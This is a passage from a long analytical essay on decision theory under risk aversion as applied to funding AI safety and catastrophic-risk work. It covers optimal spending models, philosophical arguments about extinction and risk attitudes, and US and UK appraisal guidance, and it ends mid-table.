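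The assumptions about risk and effectiveness matter much more. Jones ran ten million simulations that varied the initial risk, the share of it that could be removed, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

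Each simulation gives the best share for someone who already knows how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so the average of these shares is not quite a recommended budget. With the period fixed at ten years and Jones's ranges for everything else, the single budget that maximises expected utility is about 12% of GDP.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, avoids putting consumption and survival on one scale. In the model, a regulator minimises the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service an AI company's customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The regulator doesn't need γ to choose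 among the plans that respect the limits. But somebody has to set the limit on lost service, which means deciding how much service a lower risk of catastrophe is worth.

### Recommended and actual spending

Jones says the right level of American spending is at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year, and calls it "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Gilson, 2026).

Public budgets support his view. Mint's *AI oversight* describes the UK AI Security Institute as the best-funded agency for testing advanced models, with a budget of about £66 million a year, and puts its American equivalent's budget at $10 million a year. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that the British institute will receive another £120 million. Jones's minimum for the United States is about 31,000 times the American agency's budget.

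Spending inside AI companies is harder to count. Growiec and Prettner call the shortfall in safety research "colossal", but they rely on old estimates of about $50 million for 2020 and roughly 400 alignment researchers for 2022. These figures don't include the recent growth in monitoring, security and safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, and there seems to be no reliable current total.

Total investment in AI gives a rough upper limit on safety spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, which is less than Jones's 1% of GDP, or $310 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide figure. American safety spending of $310 billion would equal nearly a third of that trillion, and nothing the companies have published suggests that they spend close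 to that much on safety.

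## When risk aversion counts against work on catastrophic risk

In the running example, a sufficiently risk-averse funder chooses the tail programme. This assumes that catastrophe is the worst possible outcome and that the funder cares about how the world turns out. Risk aversion can favour the opposite choice if some futures are worse than extinction, or if the funder mainly wants to avoid spending money that achieves nothing.

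### Futures worse than extinction

Suppose extinction scores 0, a good future 100 and a bad future −100. The bad future might be permanent rule by a regime so cruel that most lives are not worth living. The chance of extinction is 10%, and if humanity survives, the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. A safety programme cuts the chance of extinction to 6% but does not change those two chances.

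The programme raises the chance of a good future from 54% to 56.4% and the chance of a bad one from 36% to 37.6%. Expected value rises by 0.8. The table gives the rank-dependent scores, with r(p) = p^a.

| a | Without the programme | With the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.8 | +0.80 |
| 2 | −29.9 | −29.3 | +0.63 |
| 3 | −58.0 | −57.8 | +0.28 |
| 4 | −74.7 | −74.7 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −84.7 | −84.8 | −0.16 |

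The programme lowers the score once a exceeds about 4. That level of caution is extreme, well above the limit of about 2.6 that follows from Buchak's suggestion. Someone with a = 4 would consider an even chance of extinction or a good future only as good as a guaranteed outcome worth 6.

Much less caution is enough to count against the programme if it comes from a curved f. With the exponential form, the programme lowers expected utility once k exceeds about 0.004, and a person with that k values the same even chance as much as a certain 45. In the running example, k had to reach about 0.010 before the tail programme was preferred. A funder cautious enough to choose the tail programme there would therefore reject extinction-risk work here.

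The results also depend heavily on the bad future's score. If it were −20 instead of −100, the switching points would be a ≈ 16 and k ≈ 0.045.

Rank-dependent utility can also score a risk of extinction below both certain extinction and certain survival. At a = 2, certain extinction scores 0, certain survival scores −28, and a 10% chance of extinction scores −29.9. A funder with a = 2 would therefore prefer certain extinction to the present odds, but she would still pay to cut the risk from 10% to 6%. An analyst can't tell from her view of humanity's prospects as a whole which small changes she would support.

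### Pettigrew's argument

Richard Pettigrew reaches a more startling conclusion while assuming less risk aversion. In his model, humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion very happy years and a one-in-10-million chance of a billion equally miserable years. The chance of extinction within a century is 1%, and almost all the remaining probability is on a future of middling value. A donor can lower or raise the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion.

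In expectation, lowering the risk is worth about a billion years of excellent human life. With a = 1.5, however, lowering the risk reduces the score and raising it increases the score. Pettigrew infers that a moderately risk-averse donor who wants to maximise total welfare should support a peaceful end to humanity. Mogensen explains that Pettigrew takes this as a reason to doubt setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a decision rule and accepting whatever conclusion follows.

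In this model the ranking reverses when a reaches about 1.4, compared with about 4 in the invented case above. It reverses sooner because the happy future is very unlikely here, and the rule gives unlikely good outcomes much less weight. At a = 1.5, the happy future's one-in-100,000 chance counts as about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's one-in-10-million chance counts as about one in 7 million. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely, but the ranking would not reverse until a reached about 3. The argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who thinks a long happy future is reasonably likely.

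### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew has a second argument for risk-neutral donors, who might think the first does not concern them. It builds on Buchak's view about choosing on behalf of others.

Buchak holds that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that the person cannot fairly complain that we risked too much. Since nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, she concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. She applies this to climate change, where it supports strong precautions.

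Pettigrew prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. His example is a climber who leads a roped party towards a dangerous stretch of mountain and cannot consult the others. They all agree on how much reaching the summit and avoiding injury matter, but a few are cautious enough to prefer going down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even if she and most of the party would take the risk. If the same principle governs choices about humanity's future, and most people are fairly risk averse, even a risk-neutral donor should choose as a risk-averse person would.

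In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) give a simpler explanation for the climbing case: the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, whatever the patient's attitude to risk. They also object to giving cautious people extra weight, because a person can complain that we took too little risk on her behalf as well as too much. Averaging the reasonable attitudes to risk would treat both complaints equally.

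Their objection is persuasive when applied to private donors. It is weaker for governments, because Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that elected representatives may have a reason to defer to their constituents' attitudes.

### People who may never exist

Mogensen grants that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, but argues that this cannot guide choices about the long-run future. His argument begins with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have a = 2 and therefore Allais's preferences. Each prefers gamble B to A and C to D. One policy gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok, and another gives A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok.

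Both people prefer the policy that gives them B and C. But the two policies produce the same total welfare whichever ticket is drawn. On tickets 90 to 99, for example, one person gets $5 million and the other $1 million under either policy. An analyst who adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome before applying an attitude to risk must therefore call the policies equally good. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes requires first evaluating each person's prospects by that person's own attitude to risk, and then combining the results.

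This works for a fixed group of people. But most people who might live in the far future would exist in only some possible outcomes. Someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, so we can't use her own attitude to risk to calculate how good a gamble is for her.

Mogensen considers three ways around the problem. An analyst could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have little bearing on the long-run future. She could give non-existence a welfare of zero, which some philosophers accept but Mogensen finds incredible. Or she could score each possible population by its members' risk-weighted prospects, assuming that population exists, and then apply the risk weighting again across populations. In one of Mogensen's examples, this method lowers a gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56 only because one more person, with a life worth living, would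 exist in one of its outcomes.

Pettigrew replies that we owe people a justification only for the attitude to risk that we use, not for the resulting choice, and that the theory of value can settle everything else. Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If a principle of respect supplies that reason, it can hardly allow us to override a preference that Afryea and Beom-seok share.

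Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices may affect how cautious future people are. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The first child would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be satisfied with life, but would grow up to love risk. If she defers to the attitude of the child she has, either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude implies that she should have waited and the risk-loving child's attitude implies that she should have taken the gamble.

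These objections seriously weaken the argument that everyone should act on a cautious attitude, but they don't affect Pettigrew's argument about a donor who is herself risk averse, because she needs no method for combining other people's attitudes.

### Reducing the bad futures directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a reply that also applies to the cautious donor. If she fears a long, miserable future, she can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with the same chance of a good or middling one than with the same chance of extinction.

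In the invented case, suppose another programme leaves extinction at 10% but moves four percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one. At a = 4 this programme raises the score by 7.4, while the extinction programme leaves it unchanged. The new programme dominates inaction, so it also raises the score at every other a and k. It may be much harder to achieve.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making miserable futures more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to agree, and the other routes involve war, environmental ruin or dangerous technology. They point out that advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

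The link between extinction and disempowerment matters for ordinary AI safety work too. The invented programme became unattractive only because it left the odds among surviving futures at 60:40. If it also cut the share of those futures that go badly from 40% to 38%, the overall chance of a bad future would fall from 36% to 35.7%. The programme would then dominate doing nothing, so risk aversion could not count against it. Research that makes AI systems do what people intend could plausibly both reduce extinction risk and improve the odds among surviving futures, although a cruel regime might also want obedient AI. Pettigrew's argument applies more strongly to a measure that only helps people survive a catastrophe.

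### Risk aversion about the difference made

The other route doesn't need any future worse than extinction. It begins with a funder who asks what her money will change.

In the running example, suppose the tail programme has a 4% chance of turning a catastrophe into an impaired world, which adds 60 points, and otherwise changes nothing. The broad programme has a 10% chance of turning an impaired world into a good one, which adds 40. The scores in the table are for the difference each programme makes.

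| Attitude to the difference made | Tail programme | Broad programme | Tail as a share of broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 2.4 | 4.0 | 60% |
| a = 2 | 0.096 | 0.40 | 24% |

If the funder applies risk aversion to the difference made, the tail programme falls further behind, and no value of a above 1 can put it ahead. A curved f has a similar effect. When f applies to the difference made, the tail programme's expected utility at k = 0.02 is about 51% of the broad programme's. The same kind of attitude helps the tail programme when the funder applies it to world outcomes.

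If a funder judges outcomes by the difference she makes, a catastrophe she couldn't have prevented scores zero, however bad it is for the world. So does a good future that would have happened anyway. She wants to avoid having no effect, and a programme that matters only in rare cases will usually have none.

The penalty also grows as grants get smaller. At a = 2, the full tail programme's score is 4% of its average benefit. A grant a thousandth of the size has a 0.004% chance of making the same difference, so its score is 0.004% of its average benefit. If a thousand donors each used this rule to score a grant of that size, their scores would add up to a thousandth of the score one large donor would give the full programme, although together they would fund the same work.

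### What the desire to make a difference can cost

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of risk aversion cannot come purely from concern for how good the world is. In their example, a donor named Evie believes that spending on extinction risk has the greatest expected value but only a tiny chance of making a difference. She is tempted to support global health instead and explains this as risk aversion. Her explanation works only if she is averse to risk about how much difference she makes, because the chance of extinction may be quite large, and someone averse to bad outcomes for the world might well want to reduce it.

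One of their examples uses a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, which gives 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B leaves the world at 10 on heads and raises it to slightly more than 20 on tails. B is better for the world by stochastic dominance, because both options give an even chance of 10 or a higher score, and B's higher score is greater than A's. But A is certain to add 10, while B adds either nothing or slightly more than 20. An agent who is averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A if B's advantage is small enough. At a = 2, she will choose A unless B's higher score is at least 40.

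Agents with this attitude can also defeat their shared aims. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both agents choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But if each considers only his own effect, both may choose the safe project, which saves four lives in total but does the harm twice. At a = 2, each would choose the safe project even if its harm were nearly as bad as one death.

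Funders of AI safety could easily end up in this position. If two approaches to alignment rest on opposite assumptions, one of them may be bound to fail, and a funder who backs only one has a high chance of achieving nothing. A community that backs both is much better protected. According to *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, risk avoidance, like ambiguity aversion, can give a single donor good reason to split her money. But she would be splitting it to make sure that her own gift does something, which is a different aim from making sure that somebody funds the approach that works.

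Greaves and colleagues find the same collective problem with aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect. They don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and suggest that it may express a wish for a more meaningful life, which a private donor may think worth some loss of benefit to others. This reason does little to justify the same preference in an official who spends public money.

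### Programmes that may backfire

Safety work can also do harm. For instance, a new monitoring method might lead a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back.

Suppose the tail programme prevents a catastrophe in 5% of cases and causes a catastrophe in 1%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 10% to 6%, and the probabilities of the three outcomes are the same as in the running example. A funder who cares about world outcomes should value this version as highly as the original, however risk averse she is.

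For a funder who is averse to risk in the difference she makes, the programme now has a 5% chance of adding 60 and a 1% chance of taking 60 away. The average is still 2.4, but at a = 2 the score is:

−60 + 0.99² · 60 + 0.05² · 60 ≈ −1.04

The programme's score is negative and doing nothing scores 0, so she would refuse the programme, even though it dominates doing nothing in terms of outcomes for the world. The score turns negative at an a of only about 1.4. Without the chance of harm, the score could be very small but never negative.

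The other funder cares only about world outcomes, so backfire matters to them only if it changes the overall probability of catastrophe. If the programme prevented a catastrophe in 5% of cases and caused one in 6%, it would make the world worse and everyone should oppose it. In practice it is often hard to tell whether the programme raises or lowers that probability, and ambiguity aversion then counts against it even for such a funder.

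### Rethink Priorities' calculations

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy applies several of these attitudes to actual and hypothetical charities. She models two projects that reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The risky project has more expected value than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy compares both with work on other causes, including the Against Malaria Foundation's distribution of bed nets.

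The table gives some of her results, assuming the projects' benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Risky project | Conservative project | Malaria charity |
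|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk aversion about world outcomes | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with strong ambiguity aversion | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Risk aversion about the difference made | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Strong ambiguity aversion about the change in risk | −5 | 4 | 1 |

Both existential-risk projects still score well above the malaria charity when risk aversion applies to world outcomes, but they score below zero when it applies to the difference made. The negative scores require only slight risk aversion. According to Rethink Priorities, none of the existential-risk projects is worth funding for someone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before preferring it to saving ten for certain. A risk-neutral person would need a 1% chance. In the power form of r, the 3% threshold corresponds to a value of about 1.3 for a.

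In the bottom row, lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference, whereas in the row above it, a project makes a difference only if it prevents or causes a catastrophe. By the bottom row's standard, the original tail programme is certain to make a difference of 2.4 points, so risk aversion does not penalise it. Risk aversion applies only to uncertainty about how much a project changes the probability, and in which direction. The conservative project does well under this rule because it is likely to help and unlikely to backfire, while the risky one does badly.

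A funder who wants to make a difference should therefore decide which of these two meanings she has in mind. Even an excellent programme would usually fail the standard that requires an averted catastrophe, and people might never learn whether it had passed.

Duffy warns that many of her inputs are guesses and that her model of existential risk is simplified. If the benefits last only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects' expected value is comparable to that of campaigns against caging hens. She suggests adding future suffering later, but the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, so we cannot use its results for world outcomes to answer Pettigrew.

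Rethink Priorities has since said it plans to calculate risk-weighted scores alongside expected value, partly to find options that do well under several rules. Among the long-lasting existential-risk projects in Duffy's results, the conservative project comes closest to doing so. It ranks below the malaria charity only when the funder is averse to risk about the difference she makes and counts no benefit from the project short of an averted catastrophe.

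## Which scale suits policy analysis

An official choosing between the tail programme and the broad programme needs her analysts to describe the possible outcomes, combine the experts' judgements, rank the options and suggest a budget. These tasks have different requirements, so one set of scores does not suit all four.

### Four tasks

Policy analysis should score outcomes on the riskless scale, v. How much worse an impaired world would be than a good one depends on what life would be like there, not on anyone's aversion to risk. If a briefing lists risk-weighted utilities for k = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 100, the impaired world scores 81 instead of 60. A minister will probably conclude that the damage is mild, although the higher score only reflects the analyst's risk aversion.

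The same mistake does more harm when several experts contribute. Suppose a containment specialist and an alignment specialist each think that partial success with their own measure would be 60% of the way from failure to full success. The containment specialist is relatively risk neutral, and the alignment specialist has k = 0.03. If the official asks both for utilities, she will get 60 for containment and 88 for alignment. She may then move money to alignment because its specialist is more risk averse.

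This is the practical case for Dyer and Sarin's division of labour, in which experts supply only v and the accountable body openly adds one risk attitude. They also expect a person's attitude to risk to depend on her role, so a manager may take different risks with her company's money than with her own savings. An expert's answers to lottery questions may therefore not show how she thinks the public should treat risk.

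Probabilities also need to stay separate from values. Suppose a training pause might lead to permanent international control of AI. Dana thinks this is 80% likely and would welcome it, while Eli thinks it is 20% likely and dreads it. If each scores the result they want as 1 and the other as −1, the pause has an expected value of 0.6 for both, so both vote for it. But they would not both favor the pause if they agreed on the probability of control. If that probability is p, Dana's expected value is 2p − 1 and Eli's is 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so they can't both be positive. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. An official who collects only the experts' overall recommendations will not notice it.

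An analyst needs a risk attitude to rank the options, and can put it into either the outcome scores or the weights on probabilities. To set a budget, an official also needs to know how many points of value each programme is worth once risk aversion is included, and how many the public would lose if the money came out of schools or hospitals.

### What an average of v assumes

Ranking risky options by expected v assumes relative risk neutrality, or k = 0. The axioms behind v concern steps between outcomes that are certain. They can establish that the step from an impaired world to a good one is two thirds as large as the step from catastrophe to an impaired world, but they do not imply that a 30% chance of a 40-point step is worth a sure gain of 12 points. Analysts sometimes present expected v as plain fact, to which a decision-maker can add an attitude to risk, but that description fits the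 values and probabilities, not a ranking by their average.

Utility has an advantage over riskless value in policy analysis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are complete, consistent and continuous, and obey the independence axiom, there is a utility scale u whose expectation ranks lotteries as she does. An official who accepts those axioms therefore has a reason to take the expectation of u, but not of riskless value v unless she also believes that the two scales coincide.

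Bouyssou and Vansnick conclude that an adviser can legitimately treat the two scales as one when helping someone organize her preferences. The adviser can then use whichever questions the person finds easiest, such as direct ratings or 50–50 gambles, and the results are simpler to interpret. But they also report that when experimenters asked people why their two scales differed, people pointed to features of the risky situation. Government analysts can't ask everyone whether they accept merging the scales, as a private adviser can ask her client, so if they merge them, they should at least state that they have set k to 0.

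### Whether a public body may choose k

Some people object that a government should not choose an attitude to risk for its citizens. They think officials should choose policies by expected v and leave caution to individuals.

But neutrality is also an attitude to risk. A government with k = 0 would prefer an even chance of catastrophe or a good world to a certain outcome worth 49. A citizen with k = 0.02 values that gamble the same as a certain 28, so the government imposes its attitude on her as much as a cautious government would on a neutral citizen. Choosing between the tail and broad programmes requires a value for k.

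The objection has some force against officials who set k above zero without explaining why, but it doesn't show that k should be zero by default. One common argument for zero is that a government makes many decisions, so good and bad luck even out. This works for road repairs and hospital equipment, but after human extinction there would be no further decisions to offset the loss.

It also matters who chooses. For public money, a minister seems better suited to choosing than a consensus of experts, because voters can remove her but not the experts. Voters' attitudes to risk can guide her, but future generations cannot vote, and Mogensen's argument makes it doubtful that she could defer to their attitudes even if she knew them.

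### Adding up people's preferences

Economists have a well-known reason for thinking that u is the right scale for a whole society. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem from three assumptions:

- Every person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's preferences obey them too, with the same probabilities.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

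Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, society's expected utility from a policy can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Suppose the government tosses a coin to choose between two policies. Each person's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities under the two policies, and the same is true of society's. So averaging the lists always averages society's expected utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

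Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem does not prove utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The u in the theorem represents a person's choices between lotteries and need not measure her welfare. If her welfare is v and u is a curved function of v, a society that follows the theorem adds up the curved scores instead of welfare. Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to gambling should not influence the u's that society adds up, so whether the theorem supports utilitarianism again depends on whether u and v coincide.

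The two programmes illustrate the objection. Suppose everyone agrees on the values 0, 60 and 100, but half the population has k = 0 and the other half has k = 0.03. If each person's utility runs from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for a good world, the impaired world has an average utility of 0.74. That is above the 5/7 at which the ranking switches, so society should choose the tail programme. But the theorem also allows the analyst to scale the utilities so that a tiny improvement on catastrophe counts the same for everyone. The summed utility of the impaired world is then 67% of the way from catastrophe to the good world, so society should choose the broad programme, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To choose between the scalings, the analyst has to compare different people's gains, and lottery choices alone provide no way to do that.

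Dyer and Sarin approach the problem from the other side. Suppose a group wants to add up its members' v's when outcomes are certain and their u's when outcomes are risky. A certain outcome is also a lottery, so both sums must rank certain outcomes alike. For two members with equal weights, this means:

f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) = g(v₁ + v₂)

where g is some increasing function. A small rise in v₁ changes the left side at the rate f₁'(v₁) and the right side at the rate g'(v₁ + v₂). A small rise in v₂ changes the right side at the same rate, so f₁'(v₁) must equal f₂'(v₂) whatever the two values are. That is possible only if both slopes are constant. Both members must therefore be relatively risk neutral, which Dyer and Sarin call "an extremely strong requirement".

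If the members are cautious and the group adds up their utilities u, their caution turns into a preference for equality. For two people with k = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a value of 0.5 produces the same total value as giving one of them 1 and the other 0. But their utilities add up to 1.24 in the equal case and 1 in the unequal case, although neither case involves any risk. A government may well want to favour equality, but its reason should be concern for equality rather than its members' attitudes to risk.

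Dyer and Sarin also consider rules that multiply members' scores instead of adding them, which lets the group care about how value is spread among members. If the group uses such rules for both scales, members no longer have to be risk-neutral, but they must all be risk-averse or all be risk-seeking, which is unlikely in a real electorate.

A preference for sharing the same fate is also hard to interpret. Suppose a group of two prefers a coin flip that gives both members 1 or both 0 to a coin flip that decides which member gets 1 and which gets 0. Harsanyi, and separately Ralph Keeney and Craig Kirkwood, attributed such preferences to a concern for equal outcomes. Dyer and Sarin point out that the first gamble totals 2 or 0 while the second always totals 1, so a group with no interest in equality may choose the first because it likes risk. People who accept a large accident more readily than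 many small ones could have either motive.

An official can avoid these problems by adding up everyone's v and then applying a single f to the total. She can then decide how to treat equality separately from how to treat risk. However, this breaks Harsanyi's third assumption, and she may override a preference that everyone affected shares. She still has to compare different people's v's.

### When a state can ignore risk

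Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic argument for public risk neutrality in 1970. Suppose a public project's return has a standard deviation of σ, is unrelated to national income and reaches n taxpayers in equal shares. Each person's share then has a standard deviation of σ/n. By Pratt's approximation, the cost of that risk to each person, and to all of them together, is:

each person: ½ · A_u · (σ/n)²

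all n people: ½ · A_u · σ²/n

The total cost of the risk shrinks towards zero as n grows. Suppose 40 million taxpayers, each with £40,000 a year and an A_u of 0.00005 per pound, share a project whose return has a standard deviation of £1 billion. Each person's share of the risk is £25, which costs her about 1.6 pence. The total cost is £625,000, so the government can ignore it and consider only the average return.

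The argument depends on dividing the loss among taxpayers. Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1973 that the argument fails for environmental damage that falls on everyone in full, because one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a disaster would hit everyone together, with a standard deviation of £10,000 each, the cost of the risk is about £2,500 per person and £100 billion in total, a total that rises with population. An AI catastrophe would be this kind of loss, and extinction would leave no taxpayers to share it.

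One safety programme can carry both kinds of risk. Its building costs may overrun by a few hundred million pounds, and it may fail to prevent a catastrophe. Arrow and Lind's argument covers only the uncertainty about costs.

The failure of their argument does not by itself justify a positive k, because diminishing value may be enough to explain why neutrality about money fails. Suppose everyone earns £40,000 and faces an even chance that incomes fall to £10,000. The average loss is £15,000. If v is the logarithm of income, £20,000 is halfway in value between the two incomes, so a certain loss of £20,000 is just as bad as the gamble even at k = 0. A government that treats the gamble as a certain loss of £15,000 is therefore relatively risk seeking, even if its analysts call the method risk neutral.

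### American and British guidance

The US Office of Management and Budget, a White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies how to analyse them in Circular A-4. The 2003 version says that a focus on expected values suits a society that is risk neutral about the options, and that agencies should generally assume such neutrality and explain any other assumption. The expected values are of net benefits in money. The difference between money and v hardly matters for the many regulations that cost or save each person a small amount, but it matters a great deal for a regulation meant to prevent a collapse in living standards.

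OMB issued a revised version in November 2023 after a public consultation. In a comment on the draft, the research institute LawAI (2023) asked OMB to include catastrophic and existential risks in the analysis, even those in the far future. LawAI also wanted more guidance on model uncertainty and on regulations with irreversible effects. Some economists complained that the draft neglected aggregate risk, the risk that everyone does badly at the same time.

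The 2003 version dealt with aggregate risk partly through its discount rate, the rate at which analysts reduce the value of later benefits. According to an explanation of the revision on the American Economic Association's website, agencies usually justified the old 7% rate by citing effects on investment and aggregate risk, and the revised text handles both better. The revised default rates fall gradually from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

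Raising the discount rate to represent risk is a poor way to value work on catastrophic risk. A benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years is worth about 3.4 today at 7% and about 37 at 2%. A high rate may suit a toll road that earns most in good times. But work on AI safety helps mainly in futures that would otherwise go badly, so a risk-averse analyst should value its benefits more highly, and a higher rate makes her value them less.

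*Executive Order 14192*, which Donald Trump signed on 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised text had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 and to most final rules only since 1 January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February, so American agencies went back to a general assumption of risk neutrality.

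The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, treats ordinary risks similarly. In the 2022 edition, analysts multiply the cost of each risk by its probability and correct separately for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays. The standard discount rate of 3.5% a year includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic or systemic risks that appraisals normally leave out.

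The 1% allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate is a problem when appraising AI safety programmes. It reduces the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 40%, because some disaster may wipe out the benefit first. An analyst who also lists an AI catastrophe among the outcomes may be counting the same danger twice. If a programme reduces the danger, the allowance should fall too, but a fixed discount rate leaves out this effect. For such programmes, it seems better to take that catastrophe out of the discount rate and include it among the outcomes.

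Both governments have also published an elasticity for how fast extra income loses value as income rises, which analysts can use to give more weight to gains for poorer people. It is 1.3 in the Green Book and was 1.4 in the 2023 Circular. At 1.3, an extra pound counts about two and a half times as much for someone with half the income. Like γ in Jones's models, this elasticity can look like risk aversion, but k is still zero if the elasticity describes how much people value income they are certain to receive.

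### Limits for accidents with many deaths

Safety regulators sometimes depart from expected values by setting separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this limit in inverse proportion, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The expected number of deaths at the limit then stays about the same, so large accidents get no extra weight.

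For decades Dutch planners used a guideline for hazardous plants that allowed a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for those with a hundred or more. Ten times as many deaths required a chance a hundred times smaller, so the guideline treated an accident with a hundred deaths as about a hundred times as serious as one with ten. In most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed, by contrast, the public was more willing to accept a large accident than many small ones.

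It is unclear whether the Dutch guideline reflects a risk attitude. If each death is equally bad, a k of about 0.039 per death reproduces the guideline's hundredfold ratio between a hundred deaths and ten. But that k would make an accident with a thousand deaths over a quadrillion times as serious as one with a hundred, while the guideline again implies a factor of a hundred, so a constant k explains the guideline poorly. Planners may have thought that a large accident does extra harm, for instance by destroying a whole community. Such harm belongs in v.

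Neither rule can sensibly guide decisions about extinction. For an event that killed eight billion people, the British limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the Dutch guideline about 1 in 60 billion trillion. Nobody could show that a risk is that small. The rules also set a ceiling on the risk from one site, whereas a funder choosing between two programmes needs to know how much each would reduce a risk that already exceeds any such ceiling.

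### Counting caution twice

An analyst can easily count risk aversion twice, because it can enter the analysis at several stages, often under a different name at each.

Suppose a funder has k = 0.006, which is below the switching point of the running example, so she should choose the broad programme. Her analyst wants v for the impaired world but uses a lottery question to find it. He asks her what chance of a good world, with catastrophe otherwise, is as good as a certain impaired world. She answers 67%, so he records a value of 67 instead of 60. With this higher value and k = 0.006, the utility of the impaired world rises to 0.73. This is above 5/7, so he recommends the tail programme. Each step looks reasonable, but together they count her caution twice, first in her answer to the lottery question and again in the formula.

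Experts may also build caution into their probabilities, reporting a 20% chance of catastrophe when their best estimate is 10%. If the tail programme removes 40% of the risk, it then appears to cut the chance by eight percentage points instead of four. Its gain in expected v rises from 2.4 to 4.8, which is more than the broad programme's 4.0. The official may believe she is making a neutral decision, and if she adds a positive k, she will be more cautious than she intended.

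Money values cause similar problems. The value of a statistical life already reflects people's attitudes to risk, so using it to place death on v and then adding k may count those attitudes twice. If the official also adds a special limit on catastrophes, she should be able to name the harm or principle it represents that the other figures leave out.

### A procedure for reporting results

Analysts can avoid most of these errors by reporting value, probability and risk attitude separately. The following procedure builds on Dyer and Sarin's advice.

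1. *Score the outcomes in v.* The experts compare steps between certain outcomes, including some intermediate ones, and answer no lottery questions. The analyst states what the ends of the scale represent, whether future generations count, and how bad the worst outcome is.
2. *List the probabilities.* Experts give their best estimates without a safety margin. If they disagree, the analyst reports results for each set of probabilities instead of hiding the disagreement in an average.
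3. *Calculate expected v.* The analyst labels this column "k = 0", so that nobody mistakes it for a result without a risk attitude.
4. *Calculate certainty equivalents for a range of k.* The accountable body chooses the range before it sees the results. It can do so by saying which certain outcomes it would accept in place of various gambles between the ends of the scale.
5. *Report the switching point,* or several if the ranking changes more than once, and describe it through one of those gambles.
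6. *State the chance of catastrophe under each option,* in plain percentages and with no weighting.

For the running example, the main results fit in a small table. The rows for k are certainty equivalents in units of v.

| | Neither | Tail programme | Broad programme |
|---|---|---|---|
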